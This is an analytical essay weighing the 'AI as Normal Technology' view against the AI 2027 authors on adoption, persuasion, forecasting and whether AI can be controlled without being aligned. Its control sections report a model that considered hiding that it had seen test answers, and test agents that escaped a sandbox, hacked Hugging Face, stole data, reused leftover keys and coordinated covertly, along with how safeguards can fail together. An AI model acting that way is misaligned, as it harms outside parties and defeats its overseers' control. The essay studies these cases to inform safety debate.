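By early 2026, 17 percent of doctors reported using AI for assistive diagnosis, according to the AMA's *More than 80% of physicians use AI professionally*, compared with 12 percent in 2024. The real rise may be smaller, because the AMA may have asked only doctors who used AI about particular uses. Fierce Healthcare reports that nearly 1,700 doctors took part and that 81 percent of them, or about 1,375, used AI. The 2026 edition of the AMA's *Physician AI Sentiment Report* gives a sample size of 1,342 for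 its figures on particular uses. If that sample included only AI users, the 17 percent is equivalent to about 14 percent of all doctors surveyed.

Over the same period, the share of doctors using AI to summarise medical research and standards of care tripled, from 13 to 39 percent. Doctors have therefore adopted AI quickly for reading and slowly for diagnosis, roughly as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect. Alexander could fairly answer that a summary of the standard treatment can change what a doctor prescribes as much as a second opinion can.

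### The figures for 2026

Bick and colleagues have continued their survey every quarter, making it the best available record of how AI use is changing. Their *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Equitable Growth, 2026) gives the share of people using AI, and their *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings* (2026) gives the hours it saves. The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* adds the hours people work with AI's help. TechInformed reports Census Bureau data on firms' use of AI, taken from a Federal Reserve staff note.

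| Measure | Earlier | Latest | What it bears on |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's active users | 100 million, early 2023 | Over 1 billion, July 2026 | Deployment, and how many people try AI |
| American adults using generative AI | 45 percent, August 2024 | 62 percent, May 2026 | Early adoption |
| Workers who used it for work in the past week | 28.2 percent, summer 2024 | 39.2 percent, spring 2026 | Regular use |
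| Share of work hours that AI assists | 4.1 percent, late 2024 | 6.3 percent, spring 2026 | How deeply people use it |
| Share of work hours that AI saves | 1.4 percent, late 2024 | 2.2 percent, spring 2026 | Productivity |
| American firms using AI | No comparable figure | 18 percent, end of 2025 | Adoption by organisations |

The 45 percent for August 2024 is a revised figure for the month in which Bick and colleagues first reported 39 percent.

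The figure for firms looks low partly because it counts a corner shop and a large bank equally. If one firm with 900 workers uses AI and nine firms with 10 workers each don't, only 10 percent of the firms use AI, but 91 percent of the workers are at a firm that does. A survey by the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta counted workers and found that 78 percent of the American labour force worked at firms that had adopted AI. Neither figure measures how much those firms had changed.

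Surveys of workers also produce different totals, so either side can cite an accurate figure that supports its view. The U.S. Census Bureau's *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* (2026) reports that 55 percent had used AI on the job for at least one of 11 listed tasks. Two months later, Bick and colleagues found 45 percent using it for their jobs. The list of tasks may have reminded people of uses they would otherwise have forgotten. A Gallup poll in February found that half of employees used AI at work at some point in the year but only 28 percent did so daily or weekly, according to Tom's Hardware's *Half of all US employees now use artificial intelligence at work*.

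In Bick and colleagues' survey, the share of workers using AI each week grew by 39 percent, while the hours of work it assisted grew by 54 percent. Assisted hours per weekly user therefore rose by only about a tenth, and most of the growth came from new users. They describe adoption as widespread but shallow. In more than 80 percent of occupations, at least a fifth of workers use AI, but fewer than 3 percent of job tasks have a majority of workers using it for them.

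Bick and colleagues' detailed results give some support to each side. The rate of AI use among medical secretaries, who handle sensitive records, is 17 percent, although researchers had predicted 61 percent from the content of the job. Use was also lower than predicted for prescribing treatments and checking documents for compliance, where privacy rules and the consequences of errors matter most. But special education teachers use AI at about twice the predicted rate, as do workers who repair computers and office machines. Bick and colleagues suggest that people find unexpected uses when they can decide how to do their own work, much as Alexander argued.

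People who have used generative AI for at least six months use it for more of their work tasks than newer users do. OpenAI reports that after six months its users send 50 percent more messages a day and use ChatGPT for twice as many kinds of work. Narayanan and Kapoor are right that people need time to learn, but this kind of learning seems to take months. They expect the later stage, in which organisations and laws change, to take decades, and surveys of individual users measure that stage poorly. The closest evidence is Epoch AI's *Half of employed AI users now use it for work*, which found that AI had replaced existing tasks for 27 percent of the people who use it at work and created new ones for 21 percent.

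The forecasters prefer to measure AI's spread by revenue. In the comments on Second Thoughts, Lifland wrote that anecdotes about firms struggling to integrate AI should count for little beside the growth in what firms pay for it. Newman estimated in the first half of 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic together were earning about $60 billion a year. In *AI 2027*, the leading company alone reaches $55 billion during 2026. Revenue suggests that customers find AI worth the price and aren't just curious about it. But customers can pay for AI without reorganising their work, and a small number of heavy users could account for much of the revenue.

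The share of work hours that AI saves is closer to what Narayanan and Kapoor mean by economic impact, and it rose by about half in 18 months. If it keeps growing by the same percentage, it will reach a tenth of all work hours by late 2031, or by about 2042 if it grows by the same number of hours instead. There is not yet enough data to tell which kind of growth this is. The share rose from 1.75 to 2.16 percent between the third quarter of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026, then barely changed in the second quarter.

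## Whether superintelligence is a coherent idea and how far AI can exceed people

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that superintelligence makes sense as a goal, whether or not automated AI research could reach it. In their essay, they call it "incoherent as usually conceptualized". They also think that trained people with good tools are already close to the limit of possible performance on many of the tasks people worry about.

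### Intelligence and power

Popular accounts of superintelligence often rank species by intelligence on a line, with AI far beyond humans. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that intelligence is poorly defined across species and that nobody can measure it on a single scale.

Second, AI as Normal Technology argues that what matters is power, the ability to change one's environment, rather than intelligence, and that people get most of their power from technology. People today have much the same brains as their ancestors did before farming, but they can do vastly more because they inherit knowledge and tools. On this view, AI is another tool, and better AI makes the people who use it more powerful.

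In his rebuttal for AI Futures Project, Alexander wasn't sure how much depended on this argument, but he thought it obscured more than it clarified. He answered with *On the Impossibility of Super-Sized Machines* (2017), a parody in which Ben Garfinkel and colleagues use the usual objections to superintelligence to "prove" that no machine could ever be larger than a person. Size has no single measure either. It is unclear whether a snake 40 feet long and six inches wide is larger than a person, but a jumbo jet obviously is. Alexander thinks intelligence works the same way. In his view, the question of whether Mozart was smarter than Einstein has no meaningful answer, but Mozart was certainly smarter than a tree shrew, and anyone who ignored that would make bad predictions about both.

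The parody refutes the first step. Comparing two things requires a single scale only when each is better on some measures. If one is better on all of them, it comes out ahead under any weighting. Kokotajlo defines superintelligence as an AI agent better than the best people at every important cognitive task, so his definition needs no single scale, though somebody has to decide which tasks are important.

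The second step of the argument is stronger. The person on the train is a joke about extending human abilities with machines, but the train makes her more powerful only if she can steer or stop it. The two sides disagree about whether people will be able to do that with AI. The tree shrew example also doesn't show that anything could be as far above people as people are above tree shrews.

### The Limitless debate about power

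In the June 2025 debate that Bankless published, a host raised the distinction between capability and power with Kokotajlo. As the host summarised Narayanan's view, capability belongs to the AI itself, while power consists of the permissions people grant it. People could build a very capable AI and still refuse to let it own wealth, hold legal status or lobby governments.

Kokotajlo agreed that the two were separable in principle but expected them to arrive together. He predicted that once a company had automated its research and built superintelligence, it would tell the government that China was doing the same and would soon use superintelligence throughout its economy and military. The government would then give the company whatever it asked for. He stressed that this was a prediction about politics, not the technology.

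Narayanan replied that a democracy would already have "massively lost" by the time it put AI in charge of factories and gave it legal authority, even if no catastrophe followed. He thought AI companies were too weak to force this on a public that is more apprehensive than excited about AI. In his view, banks, hospitals, schools and law firms would decide how much authority to give AI, and few would take large risks for efficiency gains he expected to be slight.

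Kokotajlo thought the gains would be massive in many fields, but argued that even a slight advantage would be enough. He asked the audience to imagine a million aliens landing on Earth, each a little better than the best humans at everything, with a population that doubled every six months. At that rate they would outnumber humanity in about six and a half years. Narayanan answered that people can choose not to let AI systems multiply and act unsupervised like the aliens. He also disliked the framing of humans against AI because it assumes that all the AI systems would collude, and he would design them to guard against one another.

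Kokotajlo's example shows that superintelligence could matter a great deal without being unfathomably clever. But the aliens in his example are already independent when they arrive, whereas AI systems would have to get their independence from people or take it. The disagreement here is mostly about whether governments and companies would resist the pressure to grant it. Kokotajlo said he would give up once companies had an army of superintelligences, which happens around March 2028 in his scenario. Narayanan said he would retire even earlier, if the race to AGI came to dominate national policy.

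### Irreducible error

Narayanan told the Limitless audience that most tasks are like writing and few are like chess. People are limited at chess by how fast they can calculate, so a computer can play far better than they can. At writing, they are limited by disagreement about what is good, by what they know of the world, and by how persuasive any text can be, and running an AI 50 times faster would not remove those limits.

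AI as Normal Technology uses the term "irreducible error" for mistakes that nobody can avoid because the world is partly random. Forecasting gives a precise example. Forecasters often measure accuracy with the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability they gave and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose an event has a 70 percent chance of happening, given everything anyone could know:

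- A perfect forecaster says 70 percent and has an average score of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7², or 0.21.
- A slightly worse forecaster says 60 percent and has an average score of 0.7 × 0.4² + 0.3 × 0.6², or 0.22.

Even a superintelligence could improve on the second forecaster by only 0.01. The other 0.21 is irreducible.

Narayanan and Kapoor think human performance is essentially at this limit in many areas. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the people work in teams and have simple automated tools. They predict the same for persuading people to act against their own self-interest. These predictions are useful because Narayanan and Kapoor suggest, in the guide published in AI as Normal Technology, that their worldview is almost tautological.

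Alexander accepted that some forecasting error is irreducible but saw no reason why the best humans should mark the limit. The most skilled person in a village is usually no match for the most skilled person in a city, and people keep breaking records that once looked final. He suggested that Narayanan and Kapoor would have put the limit of forecasting at professional pundits in 1980, at individual "superforecasters" (the unusually accurate people whom the psychologist Philip Tetlock had identified) in 2010, and at teams of superforecasters in 2020. He conceded that they had picked their example well, and that forecasting might have less room for improvement than most fields.

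He added that evolution on the savanna never selected anyone for a good Brier score. This doesn't rebut the essay, which never tied human ability to biology. Its prediction is about people with training, colleagues and tools, and Narayanan said on Limitless that an unaided "biological human" was the wrong comparison. Better methods produced many of the records on Alexander's list, which is consistent with the essay. But the prediction is testable only because it limits people to "simple automated tools". If they could use the best AI available, AI could hardly ever beat them, and the prediction could not fail.

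The limit also depends on how much a forecaster can find out. Suppose that more research would divide the events that looked 70 percent likely into two equal groups, with chances of 90 percent and 50 percent. The irreducible scores for these groups are 0.09 and 0.25, which average 0.17. The original score was 0.21, and the extra 0.04 seemed irreducible only because the forecaster lacked the time to read more.

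### Persuasion in 2026

The most thorough test of AI persuasion is *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute and several universities. It reports four preregistered experiments in which AI systems and human persuaders held nearly 19,000 conversations with 6,923 people.

In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. Nobody told them whether they were talking to a person or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political. The strongest human persuaders were 56 competitive debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours preparing, and competed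 for prizes of up to £1,000.

| Human persuaders | Points by which they shifted opinion | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 87 top performers from an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters were coached by practising against the AI that had beaten them and looking up what it would have said at any point in their old conversations. The last row uses only the second experiment. In the first experiment, before coaching, AI's lead was 6.0 points by the same calculation, so coaching seems to have helped a little, though the debaters' own improvement was not statistically significant.

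The AI's advantage came from how much it wrote. It produced 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human speed and length, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Narayanan therefore seems to be right that there is a limit to how persuasive a message of a given length can be. But he had also argued that speed matters little in tasks of this kind, and the AI's lead in these conversations depended on it.

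The result also complicates a rule of thumb that Kokotajlo had offered on Limitless, that if the best performers in a field are bunched together, they may be close to a hard limit. The human persuaders were bunched very tightly, with a typical spread within each group of about 0.7 points, yet the AI's estimated effect was well above that of every individual. The bunching probably reflected a limit on how quickly people can type out arguments rather than a limit on persuasion itself, and this favours Alexander's side.

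However, changing someone's mind about a policy is different from getting them to act against their own interests. The fourth experiment came closer to testing the latter. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. Compared with the control group, the canvassers raised the average donation by about 7 pence and the AI by about 21 pence. Donating costs money, but many people are glad to have done it, and the amount was tiny. None of the experiments tried to talk people into something plainly bad for them.

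The humans also lacked the help that the essay described, if its wording about teams and tools applies to persuasion too. They worked alone, couldn't paste text into the website, and couldn't type while waiting for a reply. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that these restrictions may have slowed the humans down. Since speed was AI's main advantage, a team of debaters with a file of prepared paragraphs might have done considerably better.

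When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations, AI's persuasive effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' from 7.3 to 0.4. Neither had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating. The experiments are strong evidence that trained people are far below the limit of persuasion in a short text conversation, but they leave the prediction about self-interest largely untested.

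### Forecasting in 2026

On September 5, 2026, an AI won the Metaculus Cup for the first time. The Cup is a seasonal tournament with hundreds of entrants on Metaculus, a forecasting website. Other AIs came second and fifth, and humans came third and fourth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. The questions varied widely and included whether any American state or EU country would restrict datacentre construction.

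The win is striking, but it doesn't quite test the essay's prediction, which was mainly about teams of trained people and geopolitical events. A forecaster who works with Preseen, a company that builds forecasting AIs, wrote in Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) that tournament results like these are "more like exhibition results than stringent head-to-head competitions". He still changed his mind about AI's chances, largely because an AI can do a week of his research in half an hour. For one question, Preseen's agent read Ethiopian election results in Amharic.

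In a closer test between January and April, Metaculus compared ten of its professional forecasters with ten of the best AI forecasting bots on 99 questions. It combined each group's forecasts into a team forecast and hid the professionals' answers from the bots. The bots scored −1.25, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −4.87 to 2.37, on a scale where zero means equal accuracy and negative scores mean the professionals did better. In the second quarter of 2025, the bots had scored −20. Individually, nine of the ten professionals still beat every bot. In February, Metaculus (2026) had projected that AI would overtake the professionals by mid-2027.

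In July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* also reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on its benchmark. One, from Cassi AI, ranked above the superforecasters' median on questions from prediction markets and forecasting platforms. But the institute had last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and had to extrapolate from them.

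Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objected in *Not So Fast* that the 2024 forecasters had worked largely alone and rarely updated their answers. In randomised experiments, teams who discussed their forecasts did better than individuals. The objection bears on the essay's prediction, and also on the Metaculus comparison if the professionals didn't confer. Good Judgment also said that Metaculus's professionals had led AI by a large margin in every competition, but that is no longer true after the spring result.

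Its other complaint was that the AIs might simply copy the market prices they are shown. Dominus (2026) calculated that, as of August 11, none of the 527 forecasters tested on ForecastBench had reliably beaten those prices, after allowing for the number tested. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest. A tie between them on these questions may therefore mean only that both are about as good as the market. Some AI developers claim to beat markets. Hindustan Times reports that one of Preseen's developers turned $35 into $1.94 million on the prediction market Kalshi in seven months, though news coverage favors traders who won.

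The forecasting prediction still narrowly held in the autumn of 2026, because AI had roughly caught up with trained people but had not clearly passed them. If human forecasters are near the limit of possible accuracy, AI should now level off. In Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, Alexander put the chance that AI will far exceed them at about 70 percent.

Alexander was answering Daniel Reeves, who co-wrote a 2010 study in which prediction markets beat simple statistical models by only 3 to 6 percent on sports results and film revenues. Alexander replied that sports leagues work hard to keep their games unpredictable. Always saying 50 percent gives a Brier score of 0.25, where lower is better. The markets improved on that by only about 0.04 in the sports data, while professional forecasters improve on it by 0.13 on Metaculus questions, which puts them at about 0.12.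 The dispute is over how much of the remaining error no forecaster could eliminate.

Alexander guessed at the answer by supposing that AI would improve on the best humans by as much as earlier advances had improved on what came before. Suppose that skilled forecasters have left a market at 50 percent on an event that will happen. By his estimates, the best possible AI would on average give it a probability between 54 and 62 percent. He admitted that the arithmetic was rough and that he had relied on AI for some of it. Narayanan and Kapoor never said how large a lead would count as "meaningful", so both sides could claim a gain of four points as support, though a gain of twelve would be much harder to dismiss.

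AI seems to be weaker at conditional questions, such as how one party's victory would change the chance of a stock market crash. In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander writes that AI did significantly worse on these than on ordinary questions when the Forecasting Research Institute tested it about a year earlier. Experts he spoke to thought it was still behind top superforecasters. Conditional forecasting may matter more for the argument about power, because anyone who wants to change the world has to predict what will happen if they act.

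## Whether AI can be controlled without being aligned

Narayanan and Kapoor base their case about safety on the possibility that people can control AI without getting its goals right, as long as it never gets far beyond what people can do with AI's help. They accept that AI will probably keep getting more capable indefinitely. The danger they describe is that capable systems acquire power and then escape human control. People who expect superintelligence doubt that anyone can stop a very capable AI from acquiring power, so they try to make sure it would use that power well. Narayanan and Kapoor think people can limit AI's power and shouldn't rely on it to behave well.

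### Filters, audits and limited access

Narayanan and Kapoor's most detailed example is about criminals misusing AI. Suppose a criminal wants to trick a company's employee into giving up a password and asks a model for a persuasive email. The model can't distinguish marketing from fraud, since the difference depends on what the sender does with the email. A model that refused to write any persuasive email would be useless to honest marketers. To judge its users' intentions, a model would need their personal data, which thieves could then try to extract from it. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want the main defences to be where the email arrives. Mail filters, browser warnings and staff training work against a phishing email whether a person or an AI wrote it.

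*AI as Normal Technology* argues that the same kind of defence would protect people from a misaligned AI, and adds several safeguards from engineering and computer security. The table applies some of these safeguards to a hypothetical AI agent that manages a hospital's appointments.

| Safeguard | What it might mean at the hospital |
|---|---|
| Auditing | Staff test the agent before they start using it, and again every few months |
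| Monitoring | A person gets an alert when the agent does something unusual |
| Least privilege | The agent can see the calendar but not medical records |
| Circuit breaker | The agent stops automatically if it cancels more than 20 appointments in an hour |
| Reversibility | Staff can restore any appointment the agent deletes |
| Oversight by AI | A simpler, more reliable AI checks each action the agent proposes |

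Narayanan and Kapoor don't want a person to approve every action an AI takes, because that person would soon approve everything without looking, or the business would lose to a less careful competitor. They expect businesses to adopt safeguards largely out of self-interest, since a badly controlled AI makes too many expensive mistakes. They also predict that supervising AI will make up a growing share of human work.

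They made the point more strongly in their September 2025 guide in AI as Normal Technology, writing that control without alignment "doesn't even seem particularly hard" and needs no scientific breakthroughs. They added that this argument is largely separate from the one about slow economic effects, so a reader can accept one without the other.

The separation matters because slow adoption doesn't restrain attackers, as Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledged in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in May 2026. A criminal can use a new capability at once, without reorganising a company. Kapoor and Narayanan's confidence about misuse depends instead on whether a capability helps attackers or defenders more, and on how well defenders prepare.

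### Alexander's intelligence agency

In his reply for the AI Futures Project, Alexander agreed that control is an important part of a safety plan. He would use it early, while AI is close to human level, to allow time to find better solutions. In the more hopeful ending of *AI 2027*, a mediocre control system helps humanity survive long enough to muddle through. He even thought control might work indefinitely if AI stayed as limited as Narayanan and Kapoor expect.

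He doubted that it would, and used a joke by the computer scientist James Mickens to explain what would then go wrong. Mickens divides the people who might attack your computer into Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, and everyone else. A good password and common sense will protect you from everyone else, but nothing will protect you from Mossad, because it will find another way to get what it wants if it can't break your encryption.

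Alexander argued that ordinary cybersecurity depends on three assumptions, all of which a hostile superintelligence would violate. The first is that you can be certain some of your tools, such as your spam filter, aren't working against you. The second is that your enemies won't spend a government's resources on attacking you in particular. The third is that even a successful hacker won't overthrow the legal order that protects you.

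Spy agencies can't rely on these assumptions either, so they work hard to find out whether their own employees are loyal. Alexander compared this to alignment. He likened Narayanan and Kapoor's strategy to using an encrypted web connection, and his own to making sure that Mossad doesn't want to kill you.

An intelligent adversary is a greater threat to a set of safeguards than accidents are, because it looks for weaknesses the safeguards share, which accidents hit only by chance. Suppose, for illustration, that three safeguards each stop 90 percent of harmful actions. If they fail independently, about 10 out of 10,000 harmful actions will get past all three. If whatever gets past one also gets past the others, about 1,000 will.

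The spy agency analogy supports control more than Alexander's comparison with web encryption suggests. Spy agencies vet their staff, but they also follow the principle of least privilege, restricting what each employee can see because vetting sometimes fails. Vetting an AI is harder than vetting a person, since both camps agree in their joint statement that alignment remains unsolved. The analogy is a stronger objection to the phishing example. A mail filter protects the employee because the criminal doesn't control it, but a misaligned agent may already be inside the company, with access to its systems.

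Most of this disagreement is about how capable AI will become. Narayanan and Kapoor write that control is much more tractable if AI won't be meaningfully more capable than people assisted by AI, especially if fears of superhuman persuasion prove unfounded. They call the idea of keeping a "galaxy brain" in a box terrifying. Alexander grants that control could last if AI stays near human level. Each side more or less accepts the other's conclusion, given the other's premise. The persuasion experiments of 2026 somewhat weakened the normal-technology premise but didn't refute it.

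A second premise, which has less to do with capability, is that the supervising AI is trustworthy. Otherwise, using AI to supervise AI doesn't make people safer. Alexander worries that, without a concerted effort, every AI will end up misaligned. In the worst ending of *AI 2027*, the United States and China rely on misaligned AIs to defend them against each other, and the AIs make a deal of their own. Narayanan and Kapoor propose giving the supervising job to simpler, more reliable systems. That could work even if the supervised AI is far more capable, or fail even if it isn't, so researchers can study it without first settling whether superintelligence is possible. Control would still depend partly on alignment, because somebody has to make the supervisors reliable.

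### Failing the early tests

Narayanan and Kapoor also expect dangerous systems to fail long before anyone trusts them with important work. Their example is the "paperclip maximizer", an imaginary AI that is told to make as many paperclips as possible and takes over the world's resources to do so. They argue that a real company would first give such a system small jobs. If a robot sent to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible ignored traffic laws or robbed the shop, its owners would shut it down and redesign it. They add that an agent trained to maximise a single score over a long period would be more ineffective than dangerous in the real world. One such agent, in a boat-racing game, learned to circle the same targets for points and never finished the race.

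Alexander answered that companies skip the tests. He gave the example of Grok, whose developer had apparently not checked whether the chatbot would take an instruction to avoid political correctness too literally. He thought the essay assumed that companies would be cautious and institutions wise, and he wanted to be prepared for reckless ones.

Narayanan and Kapoor cite self-driving cars as evidence that recklessness gets punished. Waymo has been careful and leads the industry. Uber, whose safety culture was lax, had to sell its self-driving unit, and Cruise fell behind after losing its licence. But they admit that social media went differently. People can usually tell whether a car was at fault in a crash, and the company's reputation suffers immediately, whereas researchers argue for years about whether a recommendation algorithm has harmed its users. Grok is closer to social media than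 to cars, so Alexander's example doesn't show that a hospital or an airline would be equally careless. The forecasters, though, are mostly worried about AI companies' private use of their own models, which outsiders can observe even less than social media.

Early tests also do little to guard against an AI that behaves well because it detects that it is being tested. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that leading models have already shown some deception. They call deception "a mere engineering problem, albeit an important one", and point out that developers can examine a model's internal workings, which is not possible with a deceptive person.

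In *The Hugging Face Incident* (2026), published in Astral Codex Ten, Alexander describes a case that offers some support to both sides. Anthropic's model Claude Mythos came across the answers to a test it was taking. Anthropic happened to be trying out a tool that translates a model's internal activity into words, and the tool showed Mythos considering how to hide what it had done. An AI can evidently know that it is breaking the rules and carry on. But Anthropic caught it by examining the model's internals, much as Narayanan and Kapoor suggested. Alexander attributed the discovery to luck, and a company would have to run such a tool routinely before relying on it as a safeguard.

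### The military exception

*AI as Normal Technology* leaves out military AI. Narayanan and Kapoor say it involves classified capabilities and unusual dynamics that would need a deeper analysis than they could give.

The omission affects AI as Normal Technology's argument about arms races, in which competitors deploy ever more powerful AI with too little oversight. It argues that companies race to cut corners when other people bear the harm from accidents, and that regulators can stop this by making the companies pay for that harm. It sees less reason for countries to race, because a country that adopts unsafe AI suffers most of the accidents itself. It compares civilian AI to nuclear power, which never had an arms race and lost public support in many countries after accidents. It accepts that military AI might resemble nuclear weapons, which did have an arms race.

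Alexander appreciated that they had said so openly, but he thought nobody could dismiss arms races without considering the military. America's most advanced AI comes from companies like OpenAI and Google, not from arms manufacturers. The government will hesitate to restrain those companies if the armed forces depend on them, even when restraint would otherwise be wise. He suspected that most people who oppose regulation because "we need to compete with China" would say, if pressed, that they meant military competition.

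This is one of his better objections, because it concerns the civilian companies that the essay does cover. Self-interest and regulation are supposed to keep those companies careful, but military demand could weaken regulation. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that a government in a great-power conflict might accept accidents at home to help its AI industry win, but in 2025 they saw no sign of this happening.

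"AI as Normal Technology" offers no account of how military uses of AI would be controlled, but not because Narayanan and Kapoor thought the subject unimportant. In a 2026 discussion with Kokotajlo, Kapoor ranked military use higher among his worries than Kokotajlo did, which makes the gap in the essay's argument more awkward.

### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's computers. Until then, the two sides had argued about control mostly with analogies.

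The agents were taking a cybersecurity test, and OpenAI had switched off some of their usual guardrails so that they would do the work. They escaped a test environment that was supposed to have no internet access and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. According to 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI*, there were about 1,200 agents, and about 700 took part in the attack. They exchanged over 70,000 messages and files and gained administrator access to several of Hugging Face's computer clusters. PolitiFact's *AI agents are hacking systems without any input from humans* (2026) reports that they also stole data, and that Hugging Face alerted the FBI.

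Most of the agents stopped at the same moment early on July 12, and nobody knows why. Hugging Face locked out the rest on July 13. OpenAI didn't notice until July 19, after agents in a different test had used access keys left behind by the first group to gain administrator access to one of OpenAI's own clusters.

Holistic AI (2026), a company that sells AI oversight tools, summarises two further findings. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real systems. The UK AI Security Institute found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and invented false identities to win over a reviewer. The attempt failed, and the institute's security monitoring caught it only after it had begun.

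Anthropic's rate of about one run in 47,000 isn't comparable with the institute's rate of about one in 12, because Anthropic counted only break-ins to real systems, while the institute counted any action beyond what the test allowed. Even at Anthropic's lower rate, a million runs would produce about 21 break-ins, though tests of this kind may provoke such behaviour more often than ordinary work does.

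Alexander called the Hugging Face attack a clear case of a misaligned AI going rogue. He listed mitigating factors, including the disabled guardrails and a test environment that OpenAI may have set up badly. Some people had objected that the agents were only doing what they were told, and he replied that the same was true of the paperclip maximizer. *AI 2027* had predicted that training AI to complete long tasks would give it goals based on success at those tasks. He thought this had happened and that the agents wanted the answers to the test. METR, which investigated the attack, later concluded that the agents seemed mainly to want to understand how the test was scored, which fits his explanation about equally well.

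Narayanan and Kapoor do not seem to have published a response to the July incidents. Their essay on government intervention came out two months earlier.

The incidents count most clearly against the claim in Narayanan and Kapoor's guide that AI's benefits and risks arise "when AI is deployed, not when it is developed". Models still under test, one of which OpenAI had not released, carried out a real attack on Hugging Face. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that letting an agent act on real computers is already a kind of deployment. But then deployment begins inside the laboratory, before most of the institutions they rely on have had a chance to intervene. Early testing has the same problem, because although the models did fail a test, as the essay predicted, they harmed an outside company while failing it.

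The evidence is more favourable to Narayanan and Kapoor on whether control is possible. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* reports that Hugging Face's own defences, many of them based on AI, detected the intruders. These safeguards helped, but they weren't solely responsible for stopping the attack, since most of the agents had already stopped by themselves. The SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* finds little new in the lessons for security staff, who should isolate the machines that run untrusted code and keep track of access credentials. It says only the attacker's speed and autonomy were new. If so, better use of known methods might have prevented the attack, and Narayanan and Kapoor would be right that control at this level needs no scientific breakthrough.

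The claim that control isn't particularly hard is much harder to defend after the attack. OpenAI is one of the world's most experienced AI companies and was testing these models specifically for their ability to hack, yet it didn't discover the attack until six days after it ended. The AI Safety Newsletter's *OpenAI Agents Covert Cooperation* reports that the agents had been communicating and working together without any human noticing. In 2025, the Institute for Security and Technology had run exercises that simulated a loss of control at a leading laboratory and found that monitoring and response lagged well behind what the models could do.

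The incidents are less informative about alignment. OpenAI had disabled some guardrails, so the attack is poor evidence of how its released products would behave. It also did not test Alexander's claim about far more capable systems. Alexander himself cites the policy writer Samuel Hammond's distinction between an AI that misbehaves, as these agents did, and one that has escaped its servers and is working to evade human control. OpenAI called the attack a "warning shot" and concluded that preventing another such attack would take sustained investment in both alignment and control.

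## What the authors jointly expect before 2030

The two sides disagree about takeoff, diffusion and control, but they expect much the same of the next few years. Their joint statement of November 2025 sets out five shared expectations and some points on policy. Alexander and Dean are the only *AI 2027* authors who did not co-write it.

### How the statement came about

The July 2025 workshop that led to the statement was about how far AI could automate AI research, a narrower subject than that of either essay. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology invited people from AI companies, government, universities and non-profits to discuss it for a day and a half. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers et al., 2026) reports that participants with strong views tended to fall into two groups. One expected rapid progress to very advanced AI, and the other expected slower progress that would level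 off much earlier.

The groups often misunderstood each other because they had different views of how research would be automated. In one view, each part of research that AI takes over speeds up the automation of the rest. In another, which Toner and colleagues call the "expanding pie", researchers keep finding that further progress needs a new kind of work that AI can't do yet, so people stay central however fast the field moves. In both views, AI takes over more and more tasks during the first few years. This may be why Larsen, Kapoor and Carlini found no strong near-term disagreements at the workshop.

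### Normal until strong AGI

Both sides expect AI to be a normal technology until strong AGI arrives. Until then, when AI automates a task, the people who did it can probably switch to another. In AI research, automating one part leaves another as the bottleneck, so progress speeds up, but not dramatically. Both sides also expect that strong AGI would not be a normal technology if somebody developed and deployed it within the next decade.

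The definition of strong AGI makes both points easy to accept. The statement likens it to "humans in the cloud" who match or beat top people at virtually everything, including learning new work. A worker who lost her task to such a system would find it better than her at the next one too. Anything short of strong AGI is, by definition, still worse than top people at something, so people would have other work to move to. Accepting this doesn't require an opinion on whether anyone will ever build strong AGI.

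Each side attached a reservation. The AI 2027 team thinks AI might stop being normal somewhat before strong AGI, especially if a long time passes between AI that matches top people at most jobs and AI that matches them at nearly all. Narayanan and Kapoor don't think anyone will develop strong AGI in a laboratory. They regard it as a property of a system and its environment together, and think developers could reach it only through slow feedback from the real world. According to the statement in Asterisk, strong AGI within a decade would mean that the normal-technology view had failed or was no longer useful. If strong AGI came gradually, the view might still help.

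So the agreement doesn't settle the dispute about arrival. It is also unclear whether "deployed" in the statement includes a company's internal use. In the AI 2027 scenario, the company uses its best AI only for its own research for most of 2027.

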